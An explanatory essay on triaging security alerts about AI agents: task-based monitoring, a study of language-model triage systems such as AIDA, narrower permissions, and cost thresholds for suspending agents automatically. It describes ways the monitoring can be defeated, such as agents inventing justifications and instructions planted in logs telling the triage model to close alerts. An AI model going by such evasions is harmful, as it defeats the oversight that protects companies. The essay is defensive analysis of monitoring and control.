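OpenAI's monitors check an agent's actions against its task, and an analyst can do the same with an ordinary alert. Suppose the task explains 90% of the 1,000 false alarms in the opening example, but only 10% of the 9 genuine alerts. If the system sets those alerts aside, about 108 remain, 8 of them genuine. Ten analysts could examine them all, and overall detection would fall only from 90% to 81%.

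Each of the roughly 900 alerts set aside still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine, which is above the threshold at which an alert is worth checking. The team could use its remaining capacity to check around 50 of them a day, chosen at random. These checks would also show whether the task explains as much as the team believes.

This remedy works only if the task is described honestly. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case described their attacks as authorised testing, and an agent controlled by an intruder could invent a reason for its actions. The monitoring system should therefore take the task from a record that the agent cannot change. A vague description also helps little, because "help with the accounts" could cover almost any action in the finance department.

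### Letting a language model close alerts

Automated triage predates language-model agents. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an earlier system that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' decisions, but such a system can also copy their mistakes. A language model can instead search the logs and reach its own conclusion about each alert.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The study gave the model search tools and tried five ways of organising the investigation. These missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

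The model often closed an alert after its searches found nothing, although it might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking it to check its own work didn't help. One method's review corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. The simplest method, which allowed at most three searches before a decision, had the best balance of precision and detection.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst, which fits the cost rule because wrongly closing an alert does far more harm than investigating a false alarm. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

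A simple filter would have done better than AIDA on this test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert came from either rule. Passing on those two kinds of alert and closing everything else would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test therefore shows how models go wrong, but it gives little evidence of whether AIDA can tell a harmful web-server error from a harmless one. It also covered only one attack scenario, and the main model dates from April 2025.

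If AIDA's error rates carried over to the opening example, analysts would receive about 21 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and AIDA would wrongly close one genuine alert every three or four days. Each closed alert would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of being genuine, which is above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Analysts should therefore spend some of the time they save on checking closed alerts. An attacker could also write text into the logs the model reads, including instructions to close the alert.

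Teams seem cautious about giving models the final decision. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a single long-term study of a working security centre, which found that analysts used language models to gather context and understand alerts, not to make decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

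### Narrower permissions

The other remedies change which alerts analysts open. Narrower permissions reduce the cost of missing a genuine alert. Suppose the company limits an agent to the few hundred customer records it needs, which reduces the cost of the worst theft from $500,000 to $5,000. The cost threshold then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the average alert in the opening example, with a 0.9% chance of being genuine, is no longer worth opening.

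When the agent needs something that its permissions forbid, an employee has to approve the request or do the work by hand. If this happens often, somebody will probably give the agent broad access again. Narrow permissions suit an order agent with a stable job much better than a coding agent whose needs change daily. Limiting where the coding agent can send data might help the company more than limiting what it can read.

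### When to suspend an agent automatically

In 2013, thieves broke into the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detector found their malware and raised a high-risk alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider turning off such functions common, because false positives make security teams reluctant to allow any automatic action that could disrupt the business.

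The reluctance is reasonable, since a wrong suspension costs much more than a wrong notice. Suppose suspending a retailer's order agent for an afternoon loses $20,000 in sales. The cost rule still applies, but Cf becomes the cost of a wrong suspension. The alternative to suspension is usually to wait for an analyst, so Cm becomes the extra damage an attacker would do during the wait.

| Action | Cost if the activity is harmless | Loss prevented if it is an attack | Threshold |
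| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify an analyst | $50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |
| Suspend a test agent | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Suspend the order agent during a fast theft | $20,000 | $500,000 | 3.8% |
| Suspend the order agent during a slow theft | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% |

The figures are invented, but the thresholds differ so much that one setting cannot suit every action. If each of the 1,009 alerts in the opening example suspended the order agent at a different shop for an afternoon, the 1,000 false ones would cost $20 million a day. The nine genuine ones would save at most $4.5 million, and only if each stopped a separate attack. The same alerts could reasonably suspend test agents, because their 0.9% precision is well above the threshold for that action.

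The right response to an alert also depends on how much time there is to act. In the Drift case, an analyst would have had days to act on the first login but only minutes to stop the main export. A company can therefore send a notice for such a login and reserve automatic suspension for the export.

A cheaper automatic action can also lower the threshold. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has automatically blocked network addresses in response to some of its alerts. The retailer could let its order agent keep looking up single orders but block large exports until an analyst has checked the alert. If the block costs $1,000 when the alert is wrong and stops the same $500,000 theft, the threshold falls from 3.8% to 0.2%.

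A partial block also gives attackers less to exploit. If strange messages from a customer can get the whole agent suspended, an attacker doesn't need a stolen password to stop the shop from taking orders.
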